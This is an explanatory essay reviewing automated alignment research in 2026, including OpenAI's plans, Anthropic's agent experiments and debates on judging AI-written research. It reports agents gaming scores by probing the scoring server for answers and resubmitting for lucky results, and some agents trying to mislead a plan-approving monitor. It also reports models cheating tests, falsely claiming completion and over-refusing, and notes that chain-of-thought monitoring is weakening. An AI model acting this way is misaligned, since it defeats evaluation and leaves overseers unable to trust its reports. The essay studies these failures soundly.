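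None of this tests whether an automated alignment researcher can work. OpenAI closed the team more than a year before Leike's first milestone, and he had said at the outset that the models of the time were too weak for the job. The team's end is evidence about OpenAI's commitment, which also matters for the technical plan because buying computing power speeds up alignment research only if the company uses it for that research. Other companies may behave differently, depending on how far competition pushes them all the same way, but OpenAI had made an unusually specific public promise and its head of alignment still ran short of computing power.

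### OpenAI's plan in 2026

OpenAI has since returned to the idea in a broader form. In autumn 2025 its new chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set goals of building an AI system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and, by March 2028, a fully autonomous researcher able to run its own projects, The Decoder reported. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) described the second goal more cautiously, writing that by then AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its human staff. They also wrote that the company would need AI's help to make enough progress on alignment.

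The 2023 team left others to make models good at machine-learning research in general, and concentrated on what alignment would need beyond that. The system OpenAI is now building would do both capabilities and alignment research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives alignment as one reason for building it, since an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Leike had wanted the automated alignment researcher mostly finished by mid-2026 and superintelligence alignment solved by July 2027. OpenAI now expects its automated researcher eight months after that July date.

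In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal. Its system could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by the research staff. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. These figures cover all of OpenAI's research, so they don't show how much of the agents' time went to alignment.

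OpenAI is less confident about the alignment half of the plan. It wants to reach recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors, but admits that it does not yet know how to get all the way there safely and "cannot assume" alignment will keep pace. It has promised to slow or stop work it cannot make safe enough. In the summer of 2026, it paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

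Pachocki (2026) explained in *An Alien Mind* why he is cautious. He considers the ability to check whether alignment methods have worked arguably more important, for now, than the methods themselves. OpenAI has mainly checked by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. This is becoming less reliable because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing their reasoning down. In the terms of the 2023 plan, validation is getting harder as the automated researcher comes within reach.

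Pachocki still wants to use automated research for alignment and to build up the safety case for each more capable system as it comes. He also wants companies and governments to coordinate on slowing development where necessary. His strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need them as a defence against dangerous AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, called this circular because it makes more powerful AI the answer to powerful AI. Pachocki's argument is more qualified than that criticism suggests, since he adds that the need for defences must not excuse recklessness. He wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer".

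## What have automated alignment researchers achieved so far?

In 2023, Jan Leike's team at OpenAI found GPT-4 of little use for alignment research. By April 2026, Leike had moved to Anthropic, where he and four co-authors had AI agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem his OpenAI team had posed. The agents scored far higher than two of the five researchers. Four months later, other agents at Anthropic found ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. The two Anthropic experiments are the main evidence that AI systems can do alignment research with little human help. In both, people gave the agents a numerical score to raise.

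### Nine agents and one score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in parallel on this problem. Their experiments used two small, freely available models, a weak teacher with 0.5 billion weights and a strong model with 4 billion. The score was again the performance gap recovered (PGR), where 1 means the teacher's labels worked as well as correct answers.

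The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, the kind of task on which OpenAI's 2023 methods had done worst. Two of the authors first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing and model access, or $22 per agent-hour.

Each of the nine agents wrote code and trained models in its own isolated workspace and posted its findings to a shared forum. The researchers kept the correct answers out of the workspaces. An agent could send its predictions any number of times to a separate server, which returned a PGR. The researchers did not tell the agents what steps to follow. In earlier trials, a fixed sequence of idea, plan, code and full training had made the results worse, because agents hurried into compute-heavy runs without first checking, with a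 test that used little compute, whether an idea could work.

The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Agents without these hints soon settled on a few approaches and made slower progress, but they still reached almost three times the human PGR, according to Anthropic.

### How the best methods worked

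The agents got most of their gains by using information already in the strong model. One method, with a PGR of 0.93, first searched the strong model's internal activity, without using labels, for a pattern that separated better answers from worse ones. It then compared the pattern's classifications with the weak teacher's labels and gave more weight to the examples on which they agreed. After training the strong model on those examples, it tried small random changes to the model's weights and moved toward the changes that made the model's preferences more confident and consistent. A consistent model gives an answer the same chance of being better, say 90 per cent, whichever order the two answers appear in. The method did all this 16 times and averaged the predictions, leaving out the extreme ones.

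The consistency check doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so people could in principle use it on questions they can't answer. But a model can give confident, consistent answers that are wrong.

Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, treated the weak teacher as an unreliable witness. It estimated how often the teacher was wrong on different kinds of example, then used Bayes' rule to combine the teacher's label with the strong model's own first guess. Suppose the strong model gives answer A a 70 per cent chance of being better, but the teacher, which is right 60 per cent of the time on examples like this one, picks B. The chance that A is better is then

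(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61.

The method would therefore still favor A. It trained the strong model on these revised labels, used that model to re-estimate the teacher's errors, and repeated the process.

The researchers had expected several of the successful directions to fail. They found most of the methods simple and intuitive, and they could understand and check them in far less time than it would have taken to invent them. This supports Leike's claim that ideas are easier to judge than to produce, at least when each idea comes with a score.

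### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise the PGR without solving the problem. On a maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. On a coding task, where the model had to predict whether a program was correct, agents ran the programs against tests instead. They also grouped the programs by which AI model had probably written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones.

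Other tricks exploited the scoring server. Agents changed their predictions one at a time on the five questions they were least sure about, and learned the correct answers from whether the PGR went up. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model from different random starting points, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next generation.

The researchers had worked hard to remove shortcuts from the data, but they predicted none of these. They disqualified the entries they caught, but the agents found new tricks after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours. The researchers used the chat task for the main search because it was the hardest to game.

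Even on the chat task, the 0.97 probably overstates the agents' success somewhat, because they had unlimited submissions and could keep whatever happened to do well on the test questions. The server also needed the correct answers to compute every score. People supervising a superhuman model would have to choose a method using problems they can solve and hope that it also works on the rest. The value of the result therefore depends on whether the methods transfer.

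### Did the methods work elsewhere?

Wen and colleagues applied two of the best methods from the chat task to maths and coding, changing only their settings. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, the latter about double the human result. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made the model worse on coding. It relied heavily on guesses the strong model had made before training, which were much poorer for code.

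They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's own training systems. Scores on data held back from training rose by 0.5 points, which was within the range of random variation. Anthropic described this as the agents' most effective method in its announcement, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the Bayesian method, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task.

That method uses the strong model's own preferences to correct the teacher's labels, so those preferences need to be fairly clear. Sonnet 4's untrained version showed only weak preferences when it had to answer with a single letter. The researchers suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew, since they never let it reason before answering. We can infer little about the other methods from one failed trial of this one, but the experiment still provides no evidence that the agents' work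 improves a model people use.

### Ten failures in small models

Anthropic researchers have also used agents to repair bad behaviour directly. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that starts from one example of a fault, generates similar cases, and retrains the model on them. In a model with 7 billion weights, the agent cut the rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 68 to 42 per cent on an outside benchmark. It did less well on a second model, where it had to use 85 per cent of the training data to preserve the model's existing abilities.

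A3 could choose its data and settings but not its basic method. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 much more freedom. The agents worked on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. For each failure, the work went like this:

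1. Four agents survey the published research on the failure.
2. Five research agents read the survey and each other's results. Each one picks an approach and writes a short paper about it before it has any results.
3. A monitoring agent reads the code and rejects any method that uses test data or copies the behaviour of a stronger model. Another monitor checks that the code matches the paper.
4. The research agent trains the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
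5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result, and the research agents try again, for up to 48 hours.

The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result each method closed, on three to five benchmarks per failure. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 60 per cent but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent could not score well while ignoring the hardest benchmark.

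By this measure the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure, as Anthropic reported in August. The researchers also kept back one benchmark per failure that the agents never saw. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten of these, though some were much closer to the practice material than others:

| Failure | What the agents practised on | Held-out test |
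|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Harmful requests disguised in three different ways | A different family of disguises |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | Hidden instructions in text | An agent using software tools |
| Hallucination | Claims that a source document does not support | Checking whether summaries match their sources |
| Power seeking | Text-adventure games and other scenarios | More games from the same collection |

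The selected methods also worked when the researchers used them to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The original models had 2 to 7 billion weights, so the larger ones were still small compared with commercial chatbots.

#### Were the models really safer?

The best independent check was Petri, an automated auditing tool of the kind behind Leike's optimism. It scores conversations in newly invented scenarios from 1 (safest) to 10, and nobody had used Petri scores to choose the methods. The prompt-injection score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, about 86 per cent of the way to a perfect 1. The deception score fell from 7.5 to 5.7, about 28 per cent of the way, whereas the agents had closed about 82 per cent of the gap on the deception benchmarks.

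For both failures, a method from the middle of the agents' rankings did about as well in the audit as the top-ranked one. Raising the benchmark score further may have added little safety, but Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure and treat this as an open question.

The agents also needed several benchmarks at once, because a method developed on one benchmark can improve the score on that benchmark and nothing else. When Chen and colleagues had a team work on a single prompt-injection benchmark, it closed 71 per cent of the gap. On two related benchmarks, the same method closed 2 per cent and minus 12 per cent, meaning the model got worse on the second.

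The methods also had side effects. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions, but the samples were so small that this check could usually detect only drops of more than 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods did not ruin the models, but Anthropic's phrase "without degrading capabilities" in its summary is too generous.

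A model can also look safer by refusing harmless requests. In a separate experiment, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion weights, as scored by Petri. They lowered the average score from 6.2 to 4.9. The researchers rejected 73 attempts, 69 of them at least partly because the model had begun to refuse too much, and the best rejected attempt did more than twice as well as the best accepted one. A similar run on a model with 72 billion weights lowered the average from 6.5 to 4.3 and had the same problem.

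An independent test in November 2026 had much the same result. Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, gave OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol twelve hours to repair a version of Google's Gemma 4 with its safety training removed. On questions the agent had not practised on, judgements of harmful assistance fell from 470 of 663 to 1, compared with 26 for Google's official release. Refusals of harmless requests rose from none to 25 of 348, about 7 per cent, exceeding the experimenters' limit of five percentage points.

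#### Cheating under supervision

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods their agents proposed, less than Wen and colleagues had found. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method for another chance at a high score, and one agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases the agent built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plans. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 methods ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and the researchers excluded all 39.

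The monitors helped, and so did an evaluation that returned only overall scores for a whole trained model, which made test answers much harder to extract. But the monitor that checked for cheating afterwards was also Claude Opus 4.8, and it relied partly on the agents writing down what they were doing. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating, but warns that this may not hold for future models.

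### How fair were the comparisons with people?

If the two people in the weak-to-strong experiment worked eight hours a day for seven days, they put in 112 hours between them, compared with the agents' 800. They tuned existing methods rather than inventing new ones, and the agents could start from the people's code. The human result of 0.23 is a reasonable estimate of what a week of competent tuning achieves, but not of what human researchers could do with seven times as long and permission to try anything. The $18,000 cost also leaves out the work people did to build the tests, remove many of the shortcuts and choose the starting directions.

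Chen and colleagues recruited a stronger human group of 28 researchers, who had worked in technical AI safety for two and a half years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

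But the human researchers never ran an experiment. They described a method, Chen and colleagues implemented it, and nobody could adjust it after seeing the result. The agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. It is also somewhat too high, because picking the top of many noisy scores favours lucky ones. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability, so the agents had very little to beat. Without those three, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average.

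On deception, the agents' advantage over people depends heavily on which results are compared. Anthropic's summary says that agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, compared with 20 per cent for people. But the human figure is an average over six researchers' proposals, and Claude's best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. Both of those methods were based on training the model to answer under pressure as it would if someone had asked it plainly.

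Most of the agents' advantage may therefore have come from testing and refining. As some evidence for this, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and 30 without one, and the two groups did about equally well. They take this to mean that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. The result also suggests that the human ideas were not much worse as starting points than the agents' own, although the agents were free to abandon them.

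It may not matter much for the plan to automate alignment research whether the agents had better ideas or just made more attempts. Human researchers in the study earned $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in model access, not counting the chips for training. An organisation that can afford 150 attempts will often do better than one that can afford a single good guess. This advantage disappears when each attempt takes months, or when nobody can tell which attempt was best.

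### A weaker model aligning a stronger one

The experiments with small models leave out an important part of bootstrapping, because the agents were far more capable than the models they trained. Chen and colleagues instead had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods.

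In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions. The best one closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8, which had been through all of Anthropic's alignment training. That solution used about 2,400 training examples, which Anthropic calls roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure.

That comparison favours the agent. Sonnet 5 worked to improve scores on the same kind of audit that produced the final scores, so Petri was no longer an independent test here. Anthropic's normal training also has to address many more problems than these ten. The capability gap between the two models was small, with Sonnet 5 at 156 and Opus 4.8 at 158 on a general capability index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on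 other tasks, which developers use to make models more capable.

Still, a nearly current model improved the behaviour of a slightly stronger one, and achieved most of the improvement that Anthropic's own training did on the chosen measure. This is the closest published experiment to one iteration of the bootstrapping loop.

### Other research skills

Besides finding training fixes, alignment researchers need to understand what is happening inside a model, discover faults that nobody has told them about, and decide what to study next. Benchmarks for these other skills appeared during 2026, and AI systems do worse on them than on finding fixes.

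*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on interpretability research. The agents used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into many "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Given a concept such as the Portuguese language, an agent wrote test sentences, saw which of about 131,000 features responded, and chose the one it judged to represent the concept best. The best of ten agents scored 65.8 across 20 such tasks, compared with 85.6 for features chosen by experts.

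The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features that responded to the right texts, scoring 92.9 against the experts' 98.9. But the features they chose were much worse at making the model produce the concept when the researchers amplified them, scoring 31.5 against 57.8. The agents had found features that correlated with a concept more often than features that caused it to appear. They designed sensible experiments but often misread the results, which is more worrying in an automated researcher than a shortage of ideas.

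*AuditBench* (2026) tests how well an investigator agent can find unknown faults in models. It consists of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, and the agent has to identify each model's behaviour. The paper reports that giving the agent a better tool did not always help, because the agent sometimes failed to make good use of the accurate clues the tool produced.

The weakest results are in research judgement. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced safety researchers to discuss pairs of research proposals and say which they preferred. On the 92 pairs kept for the benchmark, the best model in their August 2026 tests agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They estimate that another experienced researcher would agree 77 per cent of the time. The benchmark measures agreement with experts, who can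 be wrong about which project will succeed, but a model at 60 per cent is not yet much help in choosing between proposals.

*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) pointed out in November that no large benchmark covers AI safety research as a whole. Researchers could use such a benchmark to learn which tasks they can delegate to which models, and companies could compete on it. But it would measure only the parts of the research that someone had found a way to score.

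### How much of alignment research has a score?

In both of Anthropic's experiments, the goal was to improve a numerical score that people had chosen. Anthropic said it had picked weak-to-strong supervision because the problem was "unusually well-suited to automation", and that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat. The August experiment first appeared on Anthropic's blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title, which omits "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", describes the result more accurately.

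Work that can be scored includes making models resist jailbreaks, finding planted faults, and improving how small models behave after training. frmsaul's post lists work that remains for people, including working out how AI could cause harm, designing new metrics, making sense of surprising results, and judging whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Chen and colleagues add failures that are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and failures that appear only when an agent works for days, because each attempt would be slow and expensive.

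Nobody has measured what share of the research falls on each side. Leike has said that decisions needing research taste take up very little of his team's time. Skye and Eam suspect that most aspects of alignment may be "poorly represented by quantifiable metrics". Both could be right, because a decision that takes an afternoon can determine whether the next year's experiments are worth running.

The share of the work that agents can take over limits how much automation can help. To fit thirty years of work into nine, they would have to take over about 70 per cent of it. That figure assumes that the amount of work left for people stays the same, but Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to move from proposing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game.

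They also propose using agents' solutions to measurable problems to help automate work that has no score. If agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked across many subjects, researchers could use those methods to train better agents on tasks that people can judge only roughly, such as planning a research project. The methods would have to transfer to tasks where no one has the correct answers, and so far one of the two that Wen and colleagues carried over from chat has failed on code.

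## Can people tell good AI-written alignment research from bad?

Jan Leike's case for automated alignment research depends on his claim that people can judge an idea more easily than they can produce one. If he is right, AI systems can propose thousands of ideas and researchers can keep the good ones. Otherwise, researchers will keep some bad ones and build on them. This could happen even if no AI system tried to sabotage the work, because an honest AI, like an honest scientist, can write a persuasive paper that is wrong.

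Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI reject Leike's claim. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that "humans simply can't tell" which proposed solutions to alignment are right. They expect a real solution to require a much deeper understanding of intelligence, on which scientists have made little progress in seventy years. They also think the field has a poor record with plans written by people, such as Elon Musk's plan to build a truth-seeking AI and Yann LeCun's plan to build a submissive one. Nobody was trying to fool anyone with these plans, and people had years to think them over.

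They also describe how a review can go wrong. Developers keep rejecting the AI's flawed plans and asking for new ones until they get a plan so complicated that they can't find the flaw. If sound plans are rare, reviewers may accept mostly flawed ones even when judging a plan is much easier than producing one. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI writes 10,000 plans, of which 1 per cent are sound, and reviewers accept every sound plan and catch 90 per cent of the flawed ones. They would accept 100 sound plans and 990 flawed ones, so only about one accepted plan in eleven would be sound. To raise that to half, they would have to catch 99 per cent of the flawed plans.

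Yudkowsky and Soares's evidence about the field is weaker than their claim. They think Musk's and LeCun's plans are plainly bad, which implies that some people can recognize a bad plan. Their examples better support the narrower claim that the field has no agreed way to settle such disputes, so a bad plan can survive at a company with the money to try it.

Leike answered that if people can't recognise a good proposal, human research has the same problem. Carlsmith makes a similar point, that anyone who thinks people could solve alignment without AI must also think they could recognise a solution. But he sees a gap in this argument. People can judge a piece of work by examining it or by examining how somebody produced it. To find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, for example, you could try to follow the physics, or look into the professors' reputations and the peer review.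 People who review a colleague's research usually have good evidence that the colleague was trying to get it right, not just to please them. They have less such evidence about an AI, so they have to rely more on examining the work itself.

### Which research is easiest to check?

Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate them:

| Kind of research | How people check it | Examples in alignment |
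|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | See whether a score improved | Making a model less sycophantic |
| Normal science | Compare predictions with experiments, or check the mathematics | Testing whether auditors can find a model's hidden objective |
| Conceptual research | Think and argue about it | Describing a new threat, or planning an overall safety strategy |

Carlsmith decides whether research is conceptual by how people can check it, however much creativity went into it. He would not count Einstein's theory of relativity as conceptual research, even though it was a great conceptual advance, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. He thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science and a much weaker one in philosophy, forecasting and politics, where disagreements can last for centuries.

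Much alignment research is normal science, and Carlsmith thinks it has unusual advantages. Researchers can inspect or change anything inside a model, whereas neuroscientists have only limited access to a living brain. Alignment researchers can also repeat experiments at computer speed, often with less computing power than capabilities experiments need. This is part of why he wants to automate empirical research first.

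Carlsmith suggests several experiments that could improve how people judge conceptual research. Researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialties can reproduce those results with the model's help. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them. They could also test a model's forecasts on events after its training data ends. In each case, the experimenters know the answer and the people or models they are testing do not. Carlsmith admits that such experiments are harder to set up in philosophy or futurism, where experts often disagree about the answer. But philosophers agree to some extent on what counts as a strong objection or a new argument.

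Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP won't require major conceptual advances. He thinks it will mostly take much more of the empirical research people already do. But he makes an exception for the safety case, the argument that the finished system is safe to use, because combining many different kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk is at least partly conceptual work.

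### The overall safety assessment

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, argue that this last step could fail badly. They worry that everybody could believe the research had succeeded when it had not. They set aside the possibility that the agents sabotage the research. They also set aside the case where the agents and people find no solution, since people would then at least know that they had failed.

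Each round of bootstrapping ends with an "overall safety assessment", which estimates from all the evidence the probability that the next agent is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, developers deploy the agent, and it helps to assess its successor. When that successor will also do alignment research, the assessment must also cover whether people will be able to judge its research well enough to assess the agent after that.

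An assessment depends on what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success. This alone need not cause trouble, because people can reliably recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to write down the rules they use. A task is hard to supervise if human judgement of the result is also systematically flawed. They think two such tasks are especially important:

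- **Deciding what a measurement means.** Nobody can safely give a possibly misaligned agent the chance to do serious harm and see what happens. Researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests, signals inside the model, and weaker models they have deliberately trained to misbehave. Somebody then has to judge how much each result reveals about the real agent.
- **Combining related evidence.** Two studies may share a method, an assumption or an author's blind spot. If one is wrong, the other is then more likely to be wrong too.

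Work that seems well defined also requires judgements like these. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, what scenarios to build and how to read an ambiguous transcript. Agents may later invent the measures that other agents try to improve. People invented "performance gap recovered", the score that Anthropic's agents raised in the weak-to-strong experiment. If an agent had instead invented a subtly flawed score, every method chosen for scoring well on it could have inherited the flaw.

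### Why AI mistakes may be harder to spot

Human researchers make mistakes in these tasks too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why reviewers may find it harder to catch an AI's mistakes:

1. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
2. AI systems make mistakes that people wouldn't, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model under test that it is in a test.
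3. Copies of an agent share the same weights and training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.
4. Agents can produce research so quickly that reviewers have to rush, and a large body of research can contain connections that nobody notices.
5. A solution for superintelligence may depend on arguments that people cannot follow at all.

The first reason has the most direct support, including the earlier finding that training can make a model's wrong answers more convincing. Bowkis and colleagues add that when a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and in 29 per cent of samples GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but that may change as they give agents tasks whose results are harder to verify.

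Using models from several companies could only partly address the third reason, because in the experiment with convincing wrong answers, the errors could also fool judges from other model families.

The fifth reason is a prediction, and the evidence so far is against it. Wen and colleagues could check most of the weak-to-strong methods their agents produced much faster than they could have invented them. But those agents were improving the training of small models, and each idea came with a score, so the researchers didn't have to decide whether an argument about a superintelligence was sound.

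### Why can't researchers learn from their mistakes?

Other sciences make progress despite bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the ether, a substance that supposedly carried light, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. This kind of correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where good tests are harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues think it could fail altogether in alignment, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead developers to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone finds the mistake. They conclude that agents must perform these tasks reliably the first time.

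This is close to Yudkowsky's argument that alignment has a deadline, and it has the same weakness, which is that it applies fully only to agents that could cause irreversible harm. If developers misjudge a weaker agent, it may misbehave in ways they can survive and study. After several generations of agents, they could compare their assessments with what happened and learn how far to trust their methods. They would still have to judge whether that record applied to a much more capable agent, and they could not safely test this by deploying the agent.

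### Ten papers and one shared assumption

Bowkis and colleagues describe a case in which several research papers each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. They use it to show how an overall assessment can go wrong even if no single paper contains a mistake.

Say that people start out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the agent is scheming. Each study always gives a reassuring result if the agent is safe, and gives one half the time if it is scheming. A reassuring result therefore favours "not scheming" by two to one. If the studies are independent, the chance that a scheming agent would pass all ten is

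(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024.

A safe agent would certainly pass them. After ten reassuring results, the chance that the agent is scheming is therefore

(1/1024) / (1 + 1/1024) ≈ 0.1%.

Now suppose that all ten studies depend on one assumption about how AI agents work, which has an 80 per cent chance of being true. If it is false, the studies give reassuring results for any agent, safe or not. The chance that a scheming agent passes all ten is now

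0.8 × (1/1024) + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.201,

and the chance that the agent is scheming, given ten reassuring results, is

0.201 / (1 + 0.201) ≈ 17%.

Treating the papers as independent would make the risk seem more than a hundred times smaller than it is. Even after a thousand papers of the same kind, the risk would still be about 17 per cent, because nearly all of it comes from the chance that the assumption is false. If testing made researchers 99 per cent sure of the assumption, the same ten papers would bring the risk down to about 1 per cent.

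The result also depends on what the studies would show if the assumption were false. If their results were then random, as likely to be alarming as reassuring, ten reassuring results in a row would be strong evidence that the assumption was true, and the risk would fall back to about 0.1 per cent. Shared errors are most dangerous when they all make an agent look safer. Training agents on human approval could produce such errors if reviewers tend to approve of reassuring results.

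People may not know that the papers share an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on the persona selection model, a theory that explains a language model's behaviour by the character it has learned to play. A reviewer could spot that connection, but others may be harder to see, and some could appear suddenly. If a new agent learned to interfere with its own training, every study that had assumed this was impossible would be undermined at the same time. Engineers who write safety cases have methods for mapping related evidence, which may help with known connections. Asking an agent to pick out the few most important papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but people would have to trust the agent's choice.

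### Can agents learn to do the parts people judge badly?

Because human approval is an unreliable guide on these tasks, Bowkis and colleagues consider two other ways to train agents for them.

#### Training on easier tasks

Developers could train an agent on tasks that people can check, and rely on its skill to generalise, or carry over, to related but harder tasks. Suppose they want an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which might teach it a lot about what makes models behave honestly. But if those tests measure honesty badly, the agent will learn to predict the results of bad tests. People would also have to judge the agent's new experiment to check that the skill had carried over, and they could not judge such experiments reliably in the first place.

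Models already write well, although good writing has no exact definition. Some people see this as a sign that training on more and more tasks with clear answers will eventually give models good judgement everywhere. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people are good judges of writing, so developers could give models reliable feedback on it. Success at writing is therefore weak evidence about tasks that people judge badly.

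Carlsmith is more hopeful about generalisation, because researchers can study it on tasks they understand. They could train a model on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that they can still check. If it does well, that is some evidence that it will also do well on problems too hard for them to check. The evidence is good if the second step up in difficulty resembles the first, but much weaker if the hardest problems require a different kind of thinking. A theory of how models generalise would help researchers tell which case they are in, and Bowkis and colleagues also want one for this reason.

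#### Using AI to help people judge

The other remedy is scalable oversight, which improves people's judgement directly, often by splitting a hard question into easier ones. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides, and a person judges only the point that decides the argument. Debate suits a claim that follows from a chain of deductions, because one faulty step is enough to make the argument fail.

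A safety assessment isn't such a chain, and splitting it up leaves two problems. First, some of the smaller questions still require difficult judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to the agent that developers want to deploy. Splitting helps if these questions are easier than the original one, but nobody knows how often they are. Second, people must combine the answers, which are probabilities and may be related in the same way as the ten papers. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing scalable oversight methods have no satisfactory way to do this.

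Carlsmith also doubts that splitting an evaluation into small pieces can make up for missing expertise. He thinks a huge team of average online workers probably couldn't evaluate new research in string theory this way, even if they could also listen to AI debates. Experts checking superhuman research might be in the same position. But he points out that an alignment MVP only has to match the best human researchers, so at first people would be checking work at about the level of human experts. This makes scalable oversight more promising for the early rounds of bootstrapping than for the later ones.

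Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that could begin now. In one, a team uses an AI to hide errors in a set of research papers, and another team looks for them with AI help. This would show which kinds of error get past which kinds of review. In another, an agent condenses a large body of research into a few new studies, and a second agent tries to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. If the second agent succeeds, people would have far less to check and fewer connections to work out.

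### How well do researchers and models judge proposals?

Baig and colleagues measured one of these judgements, the choice between research proposals. For their benchmark, TASTE, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety experiments, based mostly on questions behind real proposals from an Anthropic fellowship. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The researchers had no experimental results to look at, so they could judge the proposals only by thinking and arguing about them.

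Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences between two proposals matched those of other researchers 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion increased agreement only when a researcher reported strong confidence in a preference, and these preferences matched those of researchers who had not been in the discussion 68 per cent of the time.

Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from the clearest cases, keeping 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that another expert would choose the same proposal in 77 per cent of these pairs. Experts agreed much less across the full set of proposals.

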